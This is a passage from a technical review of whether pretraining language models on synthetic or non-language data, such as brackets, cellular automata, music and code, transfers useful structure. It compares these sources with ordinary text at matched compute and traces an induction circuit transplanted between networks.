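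They also checked whether the scrambled sentences kept some of their original meaning, as they would if "good" often became "great". A simple word-counting classifier trained on normal English did much worse on scrambled sentences, so the swaps did destroy meaning. BERT might also have relearned the vocabulary from the fine-tuning examples, but the examples alone weren't enough, because a version that started from random weights had the same examples and did worse. However, they tried seven learning rates for the pretrained version and only one for the random start, which may exaggerate the gap.

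Neither check rules out that BERT learned to undo the scrambling like a cipher. Fine-tuning could move the embedding of "engaging" to where the embedding of "worst" had been, and the rest of the network could then process ordinary English. When Wu and colleagues kept the embeddings frozen and trained only the final classifier, scores fell sharply on three tasks, which fits this explanation. If so, the network would be reusing what it had learned from text on data that still had the structure of English, which is little evidence about transfer to data with a different structure.

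### Music, code and paired symbols

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, used sources that weren't language. They trained a three-layer LSTM on one source, froze its recurrent weights, and trained only new word embeddings on Spanish. As with the frozen GPT-2, the model had to learn any use of context from the first source.

They measured perplexity on Spanish. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, and a perplexity of 100 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. The table gives averages over five runs, which differed by only a few points.

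| First source | Tokens, millions | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, all equally likely | 100 | 513.7 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 100 | 493.2 |
| Piano music | 23 | 256.2 |
| Nested pairs of symbols | 100 | 171.0 |
| Flat pairs of symbols | 100 | 170.3 |
| Java code without comments | 9.5 | 139.1 |
| Japanese | 100 | 108.5 |
| English | 100 | 85.3 |
| Spanish | 100 | 52.3 |

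Data volume can't explain these results, because the Java corpus was less than a tenth the size of the random ones. Realistic word frequencies also made little difference. But the random sources are a weak baseline, because a network trained on noise does best by ignoring all earlier input, and with its weights frozen it can't later learn to use that input. A frozen LSTM with untrained weights would have been a useful additional baseline.

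Music and code both contain nested parts, such as phrases within sections or loops within functions. To test whether nesting was what helped, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky made two artificial datasets in which every symbol appears twice. In the nested one, the most recent unpaired symbol must be paired first, as in "4 7 7 9 9 4". In the flat one, the position of each pair doesn't depend on the others, so pairs can cross, as in "4 7 9 4 9 7".

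The nested source lowered perplexity by 322 points compared with random words of the same frequencies. The flat control did just as well, so pairing is enough to produce this gain, and the result is not good evidence that recursion transfers. Both sources require the network to track which earlier symbols are still unmatched.

The control doesn't show that recursion is useless. A network trained on nested pairs may well learn it. The flat source also had an advantage, because the distances between its paired symbols came from the lengths of grammatical links in Spanish sentences. That could have made up for the missing recursion.

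A later experiment removed this difference by giving crossing pairs the same distances as nested ones. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a billion artificial tokens, then fine-tuned them on English, Japanese or Basque. Crossing pairs helped most in all three languages, followed by nested pairs, blocks of ten random tokens that immediately repeat, and fully random tokens. Making 1% of the nested pairs cross lowered perplexity by about 5 points, and making 10% cross lowered it by about 9. The error bars cover five fine-tuning runs per source but not the variation between pretraining runs, so the small effects are less certain than the ranking.

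*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) explains transfer from music by listing parallels with language, such as between the return of a musical theme and the agreement of a verb with a distant subject. Such parallels are easy to find once transfer has succeeded, but they are of little use for predicting it. For example, training on nested pairs didn't help more than training on flat pairs, even though nested pairs resemble grammar more closely.

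Grammatical similarity was a better predictor of transfer among human languages. Across the 12 first languages in the 2020 study, differences from Spanish on 49 grammatical features explained 78% of the variation in perplexity, even though no two languages shared a vocabulary. The trend flattened for the most distant languages. This is fairly direct evidence that the amount of transfer depends on structure.

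### Brackets that may cross

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used this to train language models with less text. They added pre-pretraining, a short phase on synthetic data before ordinary language pretraining, and updated all the weights in both phases. The synthetic data that worked best was $k$-Shuffle Dyck, a bracket language with $k$ types of bracket.

In an ordinary bracket language, $k$-Dyck, the last bracket to open must be the first to close, as in "([{}])". Shuffle Dyck drops this rule, so "([{])}" is also valid. Let $o_j(i)$ and $c_j(i)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets of type $j$ among the first $i$ symbols. A string of length $n$ is valid if, for every type $j$,

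$$c_j(i) \le o_j(i) \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad c_j(n) = o_j(n).$$

A separate counter for each bracket type is therefore enough to check a string. Checking ordinary brackets of several types also requires tracking the order in which they opened.

Hu and colleagues predicted that a good source would be hierarchical and easy for transformers to learn in a way that extends to longer strings. Their formal test of the second condition was whether a language can be recognised by a program in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. If a C-RASP program can recognise a language, some transformer can too. Shuffle Dyck meets both conditions. Ordinary brackets of several types are hierarchical but fall outside C-RASP. A copy language, with strings such as "123123", meets neither condition.

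The experiment used a network with 160 million weights, trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. The grammar score is how often the network gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical variant. The retrieval loss is the network's loss on passages that repeat a list of words.

| First phase | Loss on web text | Grammar, % | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0 | 3.393 |
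| Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8 | 3.297 |
| Ordinary brackets, many types | 3.743 | 71.9 | 3.338 |
| Ordinary brackets, one type | 3.760 | 71.7 | 3.373 |
| Copy language | 3.792 | 71.4 | 3.341 |
| Random numbers | 3.798 | 71.2 | 3.409 |
| Random binary digits | 3.810 | 71.2 | 3.416 |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 71.0 | 3.354 |

Training on random tokens made the network slightly worse at language, although it had helped with robot control, so whatever produced that benefit can't explain the gain from brackets here. Hu and colleagues also generated imitations of the Shuffle Dyck data that kept only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples. All three did worse than the real strings, though the imitation based on triples came closest, so the rule connecting distant brackets seems to matter.

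The results support the more specific prediction less well. Shuffle Dyck and ordinary brackets with many types differed by only 0.002 in loss, well below the reported uncertainty of about 0.015 in each figure. Shuffle Dyck's clearest advantage was speed, since it worked best after 500 steps and ordinary brackets after about 1,000.

In a larger test, a network with a billion weights that trained first on about 30 million bracket tokens needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that the baseline reached after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Stern and colleagues put the improvement in loss at only about 0.6%, or 2% in perplexity. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small improvement can be equivalent to training on much more text.

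The benefit also depends on the setting. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested training on ordinary and crossing brackets before training on English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish. Stern and colleagues, summarising a recent replication, report that the gain reappeared under the original conditions but not consistently across model sizes, tokenizers and languages.

### Landmarks instead of simpler rules

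Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, questioned the C-RASP condition. They started from Noam Chomsky's idea that children are born with constraints on possible grammars. Their first source, MP-Struct, builds wordless sentence structures with nested phrases, subject-verb agreement, and phrases that move to the front and leave a marker behind. A simplified version, MP-Struct Core, keeps the fixed arrangement of phrases and puts a landmark token next to each dependency.

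The landmarks are meant to make matching brackets easier to find. In "( [ ( ] ) )", the first closing parenthesis could belong to either of two opening ones, and a landmark would identify the right one. But each landmark must stand directly beside its bracket. This rule relates two positions at once, which Mita and colleagues argue C-RASP can't express.

They trained networks with a billion weights, using three random seeds. After 500 steps on MP-Struct Core, a network needed 31% fewer steps in total to reach the baseline's final loss, compared with 29% fewer for Shuffle Dyck. The uncertainties are about six percentage points, so this doesn't show that Core is better. But if Core, which is outside C-RASP, works about as well as Shuffle Dyck, the best source inside it, then a source doesn't have to be in C-RASP to work this well. The earlier study's results with ordinary brackets of many types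 had already suggested this.

The case for landmarks is weaker. Mita and colleagues found that Core beat a version with the same kinds of dependencies in random order and no landmarks, but they acknowledge that landmarks also add tokens to the vocabulary and may change how predictable the strings are. The crossing pairs in the earlier experiments also count against the case for landmarks, because they helped more than nested pairs even though they left more possible partners open.

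The full MP-Struct, a data source modelled on grammar, saved as many training steps as Shuffle Dyck but did not improve the grammar score, which was 75.5% compared with 75.8% for the baseline.

### Cellular automata and simple procedures

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each following the same rule based on its neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible states per cell. A small neural network with fixed random weights took a cell and its eight neighbours as input and determined the cell's next state. They cut each grid into 36 patches of 2 by 2 cells, made each patch a token, and joined successive grids into a sequence of up to 2,048 tokens.

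Every sequence has a new rule, so a network has to work out the rule from the earlier grids and apply it to the current one. Away from the grid's edges, the cells that determine the next patch lie in nine tokens between 31 and 45 positions back. Predicting the sequence therefore requires retrieval and inference from examples, but no nesting.

Lee and colleagues trained networks on 164 million of these tokens, kept all the weights except those in the embeddings and output layer, and then trained on web text, mathematics or code. In their main comparisons, they report perplexities 4% to 6% lower than when training started from random weights. For the network with 1.6 billion weights, Stern and colleagues cite a reduction of 5.7%, or about 0.06 in loss. On educational web text, the gain grew from 4% with 1.6 billion weights to 6% with 3 billion.

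Code benefited more from automata with simple, easily compressed patterns, while web text and mathematics benefited more from complex ones. After fine-tuning, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose only from 36.6% to 37.9% with 32 attempts per problem. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of simple procedures, including sorting numbers, reversing a sequence, removing duplicates and tracking a stack. In small two-layer networks, each procedure helped with different skills. Pretraining on brackets raised accuracy on finding one item among 30 labelled pairs from 10% to 98%. Rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton, helped most with adding numbers written backwards. This makes some sense because each digit of the sum depends on the digits at that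 position and a carry from the previous position, much as a cell depends on its neighbours.

Shuffling the tokens within each training sequence eliminated the benefit, even though the token counts stayed the same. The experiments also tested whether pretraining just sharpens attention, as a larger spread of weights may have done in the frozen GPT-2. Forcing a randomly initialized network to focus its attention on fewer tokens didn't reproduce the gains.

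Larger models trained briefly on such procedures reached the baseline's loss with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. The match between source and target also mattered. In separate tests, training a model to remove duplicates helped with both Wikipedia text and Java, while training it to sort helped only with Wikipedia text.

Some of these gains shrink against stronger baselines, as the earlier test of starting scales showed.

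### Data from two networks that start with nothing

A person still has to choose the brackets or the automaton, whereas in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a generator network produces the training data for a learner network. Both start from random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, and the learner is trained to predict the bytes those programs output.

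The generator's reward measures how strongly a program's output would push the learner's weights along the direction they have moved over the second half of training so far. Output that the learner already predicts well produces almost no push, and noise pushes in unrelated directions. If the reward were the learner's error, the generator could score well by producing random noise, which is hard to predict but teaches the learner nothing. The generator soon produced programs for number patterns, including one for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512. Random sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce a Fibonacci program.

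The researchers then measured how well the learner predicted real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, without any training on them. Its loss fell steadily as they spent more computation $C$ on self-play, following

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted separately for each kind of data. They used text and DNA to choose the training settings, but no real data ever changed the weights.

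This is unusually clean evidence for shared structure. The network never trains on the target task, so it can't be doing well because that training started more easily. Its training data doesn't overlap with the target data either. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the result, because programs sampled at random from the same language gave much slower progress.

It is less clear how rich the shared structure is. An ordinary file compressor also shortens text, sound and pictures, just by finding repeats. The learner did acquire more than copying, since it could reverse strings and add numbers when given enough examples in its input. But the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and good predictions of real data might still depend mostly on simple adaptation to recent bytes.

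Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on sentences from artificial grammars with nested phrases. Training on this grammar data worked better than self-play for text and code, but self-play worked much better for images, music, audio and speech.

### Whether any theory predicts the winner

Recursion is a poor predictor of which training data helps. Flat pairs worked as well as nested pairs, crossing pairs worked better, and cellular automata helped without any nesting. Adding the C-RASP condition doesn't solve the problem, since two sources outside C-RASP did about as well as Shuffle Dyck. Partners that are easy to find would explain why landmarks helped, but not why crossing pairs did.

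Long-range retrieval seems to track the benefit of a first training phase more closely than grammar scores do. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared Shuffle Dyck, MP-Struct Core, duplicate removal, cellular automata and extra text as first phases. Scores on ten benchmarks rose only with sources that improved the repeated-list test, and didn't consistently follow grammar scores. The bracket experiments by Hu and colleagues weakly support this. Across the eight rows of their table, loss on web text has a correlation of about 0.8 with retrieval loss and about −0.6 with grammar scores. With only eight rows, that difference in strength could easily be chance.

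The copy language is an exception because it improved retrieval about as much as ordinary brackets with many types did, yet loss on web text was slightly worse than with no first phase. Some of the benchmarks also require the network to find information earlier in a passage, so they partly measure retrieval themselves. Researchers measure retrieval after the text training, so they can't yet use this theory to choose a source in advance.

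The ranking of pretraining sources changes with the target. Grammar data beat self-play on text but lost to it on images, and simple automata worked better for code while complex ones worked better for prose. A score that depends only on the source, such as its complexity or learnability, therefore can't predict the best source for every target, because it would rank the sources the same way each time.

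The modest version of the shared-structure explanation predicts these reversals, since different targets need different computations. But it predicts which source will work best only if someone can say which computation the target needs before seeing the results. That is feasible for backwards addition, where the carry rule is known. For English, researchers have mostly tried several sources and explained the best one afterwards.

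## Synthetic structure compared with the same effort spent on text

A training phase on brackets or automata uses computation that could have gone into training on more text. The most direct way to compare structure with data is therefore to train one network on synthetic sequences and another on ordinary text with the same effort, though the result depends on how effort is measured.

### Three ways to match the effort

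Suppose training on a million tokens of text takes 10 units of computation, and training on a million synthetic tokens takes 8 because their smaller vocabulary needs a smaller output layer. The hypothetical runs below compare a network trained first on synthetic data with one trained only on text.

| Comparison | With synthetic data | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 10M synthetic, 100M text: 1,080 units | 100M text: 1,000 units |
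| Matched tokens | 10M synthetic, 100M text: 1,080 units | 110M text: 1,100 units |
| Matched compute | 12.5M synthetic, 90M text: 1,000 units | 100M text: 1,000 units |

Only the last two comparisons test whether the synthetic phase does more good than the text it replaces.

Jiang and colleagues added procedural data to a fixed amount of text in some experiments and used it to replace a larger amount of text in others. The 33% reduction in training tokens that Hu and colleagues reported for brackets counts the bracket tokens, so it implies that brackets helped more than an equal number of text tokens. If that held generally, brackets would easily outperform text when the number of tokens is the same.

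### Four sources at equal compute

In October 2026, Stern and colleagues ran that comparison with four sources: the crossing brackets of Hu and colleagues, the automata of Lee and colleagues, computer code from GitHub, and a new artificial language. A document in this language declares names with values and later repeats them. After "declare r Q S T", for example, the document might later contain "reference r Q S T". The values are mostly random, so a network can predict the second "Q S T" only by finding the declaration.

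They measured loss on web text in bits per byte, which is the network's total loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes. For most of the matched comparisons, they searched for the best network size and learning rate separately for each source and budget, with up to 30 trials per search, then trained the best configuration with three random seeds. Few of the earlier studies made such a fair comparison with the random-start network.

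The experiments with plentiful text used three budgets, counted in arithmetic operations. The table shows the loss when 5% of the budget went to the first phase. "Other web text" is a control that used a different web corpus.

| First phase | $10^{18}$ operations | $3 \times 10^{18}$ | $9 \times 10^{18}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Other web text | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |
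| Automata | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| Brackets | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| Declarations | 0.9827 | 0.9265 | 0.8758 |
| Code | 0.9822 | 0.9270 | 0.8753 |

Every source except text made the result slightly worse at every budget. Spending only 1% on the first phase hurt less at the two smaller budgets but still didn't help. The losses did not suggest that any source would catch up at a larger budget.

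The second test limited the text to 100 million tokens and the compute to $10^{18}$ operations. Repeating the text gave a lower loss than using 1%, 5% or 10% of the compute on any of the three synthetic sources. This is the most surprising result, because scarce text is the main reason for wanting synthetic data. But the scarcity was mild. The compute limit and network sizes imply only about three passes through the text, and earlier work that Stern and colleagues cite found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text. Synthetic data might do better if the alternative were a twentieth pass through the text.

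The third test used a network with 881 million weights, trained on 50 billion tokens, about 12 times the optimal number for its size. One version used only text, and the others replaced the first 0.5 billion tokens with brackets or automata. This matched the versions on tokens rather than compute, but the difference is small in a large network. Neither brackets nor automata lowered the loss compared with text alone. On 22 benchmarks, the text-only network scored 0.263, the automata network 0.264 and the bracket network 0.262.

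A few benchmark results favoured a first phase. At the smallest budget with plentiful text, 5% of declarations raised the score on the same collection from 0.088 to 0.108. But 1% of other web text raised it to 0.106, so the gain doesn't require synthetic structure.

### When the synthetic phase is free

The synthetic sources did better when given extra compute. Stern and colleagues trained a network with 336 million weights on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text, with or without an extra synthetic phase. Brackets and automata each lowered the loss at 50 million and 100 million tokens. At 1 billion tokens, with the best starting weights for each method, the gain was no larger than the variation between seeds.

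They conclude that synthetic data can teach useful priors when text is very scarce. That is plausible, but the result would also make sense if the automata phase only made the start of training easier. With the batch size they used, 50 million tokens amount to only about 760 weight updates, so the random-start network had hardly begun to train. The best automata phase for that amount of text was 500 million tokens long, ten times the length of the text. They didn't include a phase of independent random tokens, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

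### The starting scale of the embeddings

Stern and colleagues reproduced a result from Lee and colleagues and found that the choice of starting weights had a larger effect than the synthetic data. They trained a network with 400 million weights on about 9 billion tokens of web text, with or without a first phase of 164 million automata tokens. Perplexity was 5.4% lower with the automata phase, compared with 8.6% in the original study. Stern and colleagues attribute the difference to details of the network and data that the original paper doesn't specify.

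The gain disappeared when both networks' embeddings started with a spread of 0.02 instead of 1. If the random-start network originally had a perplexity of 20, the automata phase would have lowered it to 18.9, and the smaller embeddings alone to 18.2.

The likely reason is that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector that begins as the token's embedding. If the embedding is large, the first layers have little effect on the vector until their outputs have grown. A body already trained on automata with large embeddings has had time to adjust, so it would have an advantage over a random body when text training begins with a new table of large embeddings. It would lose most of that advantage if the new embeddings were small. Stern and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, but it fits their results.

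This is some of the best evidence for the easier-start explanation in language modelling. Changing one number before training helped more than training on 164 million tokens of carefully selected automata. The result also weakens Lee and colleagues' argument against that explanation. They found that in a network with 3 billion weights, the improvement in perplexity lasted through 98 billion tokens while the gain in speed kept growing. They concluded that the gains weren't fragile artifacts of initialization, but a badly scaled start can also hold a network back for billions of tokens.

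Still, the experiment doesn't prove that the automata taught nothing. A well-scaled network may learn to retrieve earlier tokens so quickly that learning it in an earlier phase makes no difference. Stern and colleagues also didn't retune the amount of automata data after changing the embeddings. The best initialization also depends on the architecture. A third scheme, which sets the scale of each matrix from its dimensions, worked best at 1 billion tokens in the network used for their other experiments, but not in this one. With either of the other two schemes, the synthetic phases still appeared to help at 1 billion tokens, so a researcher who tries only one scheme could conclude either that these phases help or that they don't.

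Lee and colleagues also reported that 164 million automata tokens made a better first phase than 1.6 billion tokens of good text. This is weaker evidence that structure matters more than volume than it appears, because they reset the optimizer after the text phase. Resetting it can make a text control worse, so the comparison probably understated the value of the extra text.

### Forgetting the synthetic data

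Stern and colleagues suggest that synthetic data may fail to help because text training overwrites what the network learned from it. Their evidence is that networks first trained on automata, brackets or code got worse at predicting that data as soon as text training began.

The rise for the two synthetic sources might only mean that the network had learned that those tokens no longer occur. They argue that this can't fully explain the rise for code, since many of its words still appear in ordinary text. That is reasonable, but a network that now predicts prose after those words could predict code badly without having lost any useful computation.

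The researchers then spread the same amount of synthetic data through the whole run, as 5% of every batch. The networks kept improving on the synthetic data, but loss on web text improved only slightly and not always significantly. This suggests that forgetting wasn't the main obstacle, because preventing it should then have helped more. The researchers didn't tune these runs, so a better mixture might still help more.

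### Other languages and other seeds

The inconsistent gains from brackets in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* came from added compute. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar combined four bracket languages with six natural languages and trained each network with three seeds. The table shows how many combinations gave the same result with all three seeds for the smallest of their three network sizes.

| Tokenizer | Gain with every seed | Loss with every seed | Mixed |
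|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

If brackets made no difference and each run were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, about 3 of the 24 combinations in each row would show a gain with every seed, and about 3 would show a loss with every seed. So brackets clearly tended to help with the Llama tokenizer, while the Gemma results look much more like chance. The combinations aren't independent, because several share the same random-start runs, but the difference between the tokenizers is large. One possible reason is that the Gemma tokenizer splits numbers into digits. A bracket that the researchers wrote as 209 became three tokens, so the network had to learn to read numbers before it could match brackets.

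English benefited most consistently, with gains from every seed in seven of its eight combinations. But in the largest network with the Gemma tokenizer, ordinary brackets of 128 types saved 18% of the English tokens with one seed and 21% with another, while a third seed did worse than the baseline, scoring −19%. These percentages may exaggerate small differences in loss, but results vary enough between seeds that the 33% saving, which came from a single run, is weak evidence.

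The researchers had expected crossing brackets to help most with languages whose grammatical links often cross, but they found no consistent relationship. This is evidence against the idea that training on brackets prepares a network for a specific feature of grammar.

*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* reports more reliable gains. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on piano music, artificial grammars, automata, proteins or random numbers, then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. They ran five seeds per source. Networks trained first on the best sources matched the final loss of a randomly initialized network with about 60% as many tokens in total. All weights were initialized with a spread of 0.02, so oversized embeddings can't explain these gains. But the researchers used the same training settings throughout, and these may not have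 suited the randomly initialized network. Training first on random numbers also helped slightly, which suggests part of the gain came from an easier start.

A first phase of English Wikipedia did much better than all of these, even though English made up only a third of the target text. It was also the only source that clearly improved scores on language benchmarks, by 1.2 percentage points without fine-tuning. The most helpful automata added 0.4 points, with a plausible range from −0.2 to 1.1. Non-language data was thus a partial substitute for text in lowering the loss, but it was less efficient than more text and did not reliably improve benchmark scores.

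### Gains that the loss may not show

The strongest evidence in favour of synthetic data comes from benchmarks. Yamaguchi and colleagues, who published a month before Stern and colleagues, trained networks with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, using four mixtures of text, code and mathematics. Training first on about 1 billion bracket tokens raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points at the three sizes. It beat an equally long phase of extra text in 10 of the 12 combinations of size and mixture.

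The gains persisted in longer runs. A network with 3 billion weights scored 62.3 after training on brackets and then 63 billion tokens of ordinary data, while one that started from random weights scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Even counting the bracket tokens, the first network used at least 20 billion fewer, so by that measure brackets helped more than the same amount of text. The exact saving depends on a 0.3-point difference in scores, but the networks trained on brackets scored higher in all 14 comparisons from longer runs, including those between networks with 7 billion weights.

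These results conflict less directly with the loss measurements than they seem to. Yamaguchi and colleagues don't claim a lower loss on held-out text. In the 881-million-weight test, which used three seeds, benchmark scores varied by almost a point between runs of the same method, so the test could easily have missed a one-point gain.

The benchmark evidence also has weaknesses. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran nearly all their configurations with one seed, and used one set of starting weights and the same learning rate for both methods at each size, so an easier start could explain some of the gain. A first phase of duplicate removal lowered the average score by 7.2 points. They suggest that this task failed because the network only has to remember which tokens have occurred, not find a particular earlier position. But a phase that taught nothing useful should leave the score about where it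 was. The drop suggests that the phase left the weights in a bad state, which 21 billion tokens of further training didn't repair.

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, provide better evidence that a specific computation matters. Their synthetic data consist of instructions that add items to a stack or remove the most recent one, followed by a list of what remains. They trained networks on about one synthetic token for every 100 text tokens, then fine-tuned them on questions that require several steps, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace.

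In the model with 135 million weights, the stack phase raised the score on one set of questions by 3.9 points out of 100 but left the loss on text about the same. In the model with 360 million weights, it made the loss slightly worse, yet scores still rose on two of the three sets. Scores improved on questions in which each step depends on the previous answer, but not consistently on questions that compare or combine separate facts.

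The researchers then replaced the stack with a queue, which removes the oldest item instead of the most recent. The data looked similar and the later loss on text was about the same, but the queue network did worse on the questions than a network with no first phase, so a general benefit from any first phase can't explain the results. In a separate test on artificial chains, a statistics-only start and shuffled weights both did much worse than the intact stack-trained weights. That test had no text training in between, so it shows only that training on the stack gave the network something useful for chains, not that the same structure survived text training.

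For these questions, mixing synthetic data into the whole run helped much less than training on it in a separate first phase, and training on the stack after the text removed the benefit.

### Why losing to text leaves transfer possible

Suppose a synthetic phase uses as much computation as training on 10 million text tokens and teaches the network to retrieve earlier items, which it would otherwise have needed 6 million text tokens to learn. Structure has transferred, but the network is still 4 million tokens behind one that spent the same computation only on text. In general, if the phase uses as much computation as $s$ text tokens and saves $t$ of them, it helps whenever $t > 0$, but $t$ must exceed $s$ for it to help more than text would. If the phase does worse than text in a comparison with matched computation, that shows only that $t < s$, and the phase may still have helped.

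The results of Stern and colleagues with plentiful text allow a rough estimate of $t$. Without a first phase, the loss fell from 0.9794 to 0.8733 as compute $C$ grew ninefold, which is roughly proportional to $C^{-0.052}$. If the first phase taught nothing, spending 5% of the budget on it would multiply the loss by

$$0.95^{-0.052} \approx 1.0027.$$

That predicts losses of 0.9820, 0.9259 and 0.8756 at the three budgets. The synthetic sources gave losses of 0.9827 to 0.9830, 0.9265 to 0.9272 and 0.8758 to 0.8765, all slightly higher than predicted. So in these runs the synthetic phases saved approximately no text, and may have done a little harm. This is a stronger negative result than finding that synthetic data is less useful than text. It agrees with the added-compute test, where the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens, because even the smallest of these runs used nearly that much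 text.

Synthetic structure can help earlier in training even if the saving is zero by the end. Fittschen and colleagues found that the advantage of a transferred circuit fades as a randomly initialized network forms its own. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which searches for programs that generate useful first-phase data, likewise describes the usual benefit of synthetic structure as efficiency. With enough text, this benefit can disappear from the final loss even though transfer occurred.

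The loss can also hide a lasting benefit, because it is an average over all kinds of text. If one byte in 500 depended on following a chain of facts, and a stack phase permanently lowered the loss on those bytes by 0.2 bits, the average would fall by 0.0004 bits per byte. In these experiments, the average often varied by about that much between seeds.

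## One transferred circuit taken apart

Researchers can't tell from the average loss which computation, if any, a network kept from its first training phase. They have to examine or alter the network's parts. Fittschen and colleagues did this most thoroughly, in November 2026. They used the transplants and the hand-built circuit outlined earlier in their search for the cause of an early advantage in learning English.

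### How the circuit continues "a b c a b"

Suppose the text so far is "a b c a b" and each letter is one token. The natural continuation is "c", because "c" followed the earlier "b". An induction circuit finds this "c" in two steps, each in a different layer.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the current vector. The vector at "c" then records both that the token is "c" and that it came after "b". In a later layer, an induction head at the final "b" has a query that matches the key "came after b", so it attends to "c" and copies its identity forward, which raises the probability of "c" as the next token. The circuit needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "c" and the final "b" share no information until the first head writes "b" into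 the vector at "c".

Neither head uses the meaning of a token. The previous-token head selects by position alone, and the induction head only checks whether two tokens are the same. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads in large language models that copy exact tokens, as this circuit does, from heads that copy whole concepts. Disabling the token-copying heads mainly harms verbatim copying, while disabling the concept-copying heads harms tasks that depend on what words mean.

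Networks tend to acquire such circuits abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small network had to label an item using two labelled examples in its input. It got stuck at 50% accuracy, picking one of the two labels at random, until induction heads formed and the loss suddenly fell. A network that starts with the circuit could skip that plateau.

### Which sources gave a head start

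Fittschen and colleagues used a network with 127 million weights and 12 layers of 12 heads each. They first trained it on English, German or Turkish web text, on English text with each word replaced by its part of speech, or on Shuffle-Dyck, the bracket language in which pairs may cross. They called the resulting network a donor and then trained it on English.

Between the phases, they reset the network's embeddings and output layer to random values and trained a new tokenizer. Nothing tied to particular tokens could carry over, so any benefit had to come from the remaining layers. The table shows the percentage by which the first phase lowered perplexity, compared with a random start, after English phases of different lengths. Each figure is for the best of five donor sizes, from 1 million to 100 million words, so it slightly overstates the benefit of every source.

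| First phase | 10M words of English | 30M | 100M | 300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| Turkish | 37 | 13 | 0 | not run |
| German | 35 | 14 | 2 | not run |
| Parts of speech | 20 | 13 | 2 | not run |
| Shuffle-Dyck | 11 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

After 10 million words, Turkish gave about four fifths of the gain from English, so most of the early gain can't be knowledge of English. Turkish is unrelated to English and usually puts the verb last, yet it helped about as much as German, a close relative of English. In the earlier LSTM experiments, by contrast, grammatical similarity predicted transfer well. The part-of-speech donor, trained only on the order of word classes, still gave nearly half the gain.

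The brackets helped least at this stage, although their long-range dependencies are supposed to resemble grammar. The donors had the same range of training lengths, so neither the amount of training nor a general benefit from any prior training explains the ordering.

### The lead lasts while only one network has the circuit

To find induction heads, the researchers fed each network 128 random tokens followed by the same 128. At each repeated token, they measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the first occurrence. A perfect induction head would score 1, and heads in a random network score about 0.006. The test works even with new embeddings, because it doesn't depend on what any token means.

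They then followed the scores through a single run of 100 million words. The network with the English donor formed strong induction heads first, and its lead in perplexity peaked at about 30% while the random-start network still had no such heads. The random-start network formed its own between about 15 and 30 million words. The lead shrank over the same period and was about 4% by the end of the run. With the part-of-speech donor, the lead peaked at 17% and fell to zero. These leads don't exactly match the table, which compares separate runs of each length.

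The model also kept using the donor's heads in the second phase. When the researchers trained the same English donor three times, with different embeddings, tokenizers and data order, the same three induction heads appeared each time, and only one other head qualified in any run. Three runs from one random body produced induction heads in 12 places, with none in common.

### Transplanting the circuit and erasing it

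A lead that rises and falls with the circuit could still have another cause. To test whether the circuit was responsible, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the English donor into a random network and, separately, replaced the same parts of the donor with new random weights. The table gives the share of the donor's gain that remained after 30 million words of English, with a random start as 0% and the full donor as 100%.

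| Parts | Transplanted into a random network | Erased from the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14 | 30 |
| First layer, 6 random heads | 37 | 28 |
| First layer, 4 induction heads | 39 | 14 |
| First layer, 2 previous-token heads | 64 | 28 |
| First layer, all 6 circuit heads | 79 | 6 |
| 6 circuit heads only | 15 | 59 |
| 6 random heads only | −12 | 97 |

The first layer and the six circuit heads together recovered 79% of the gain, while the first layer and six random heads from the same layers of the donor recovered 37%. The first layer alone recovered 14%, so the circuit heads added 65 percentage points and the random heads added 23.

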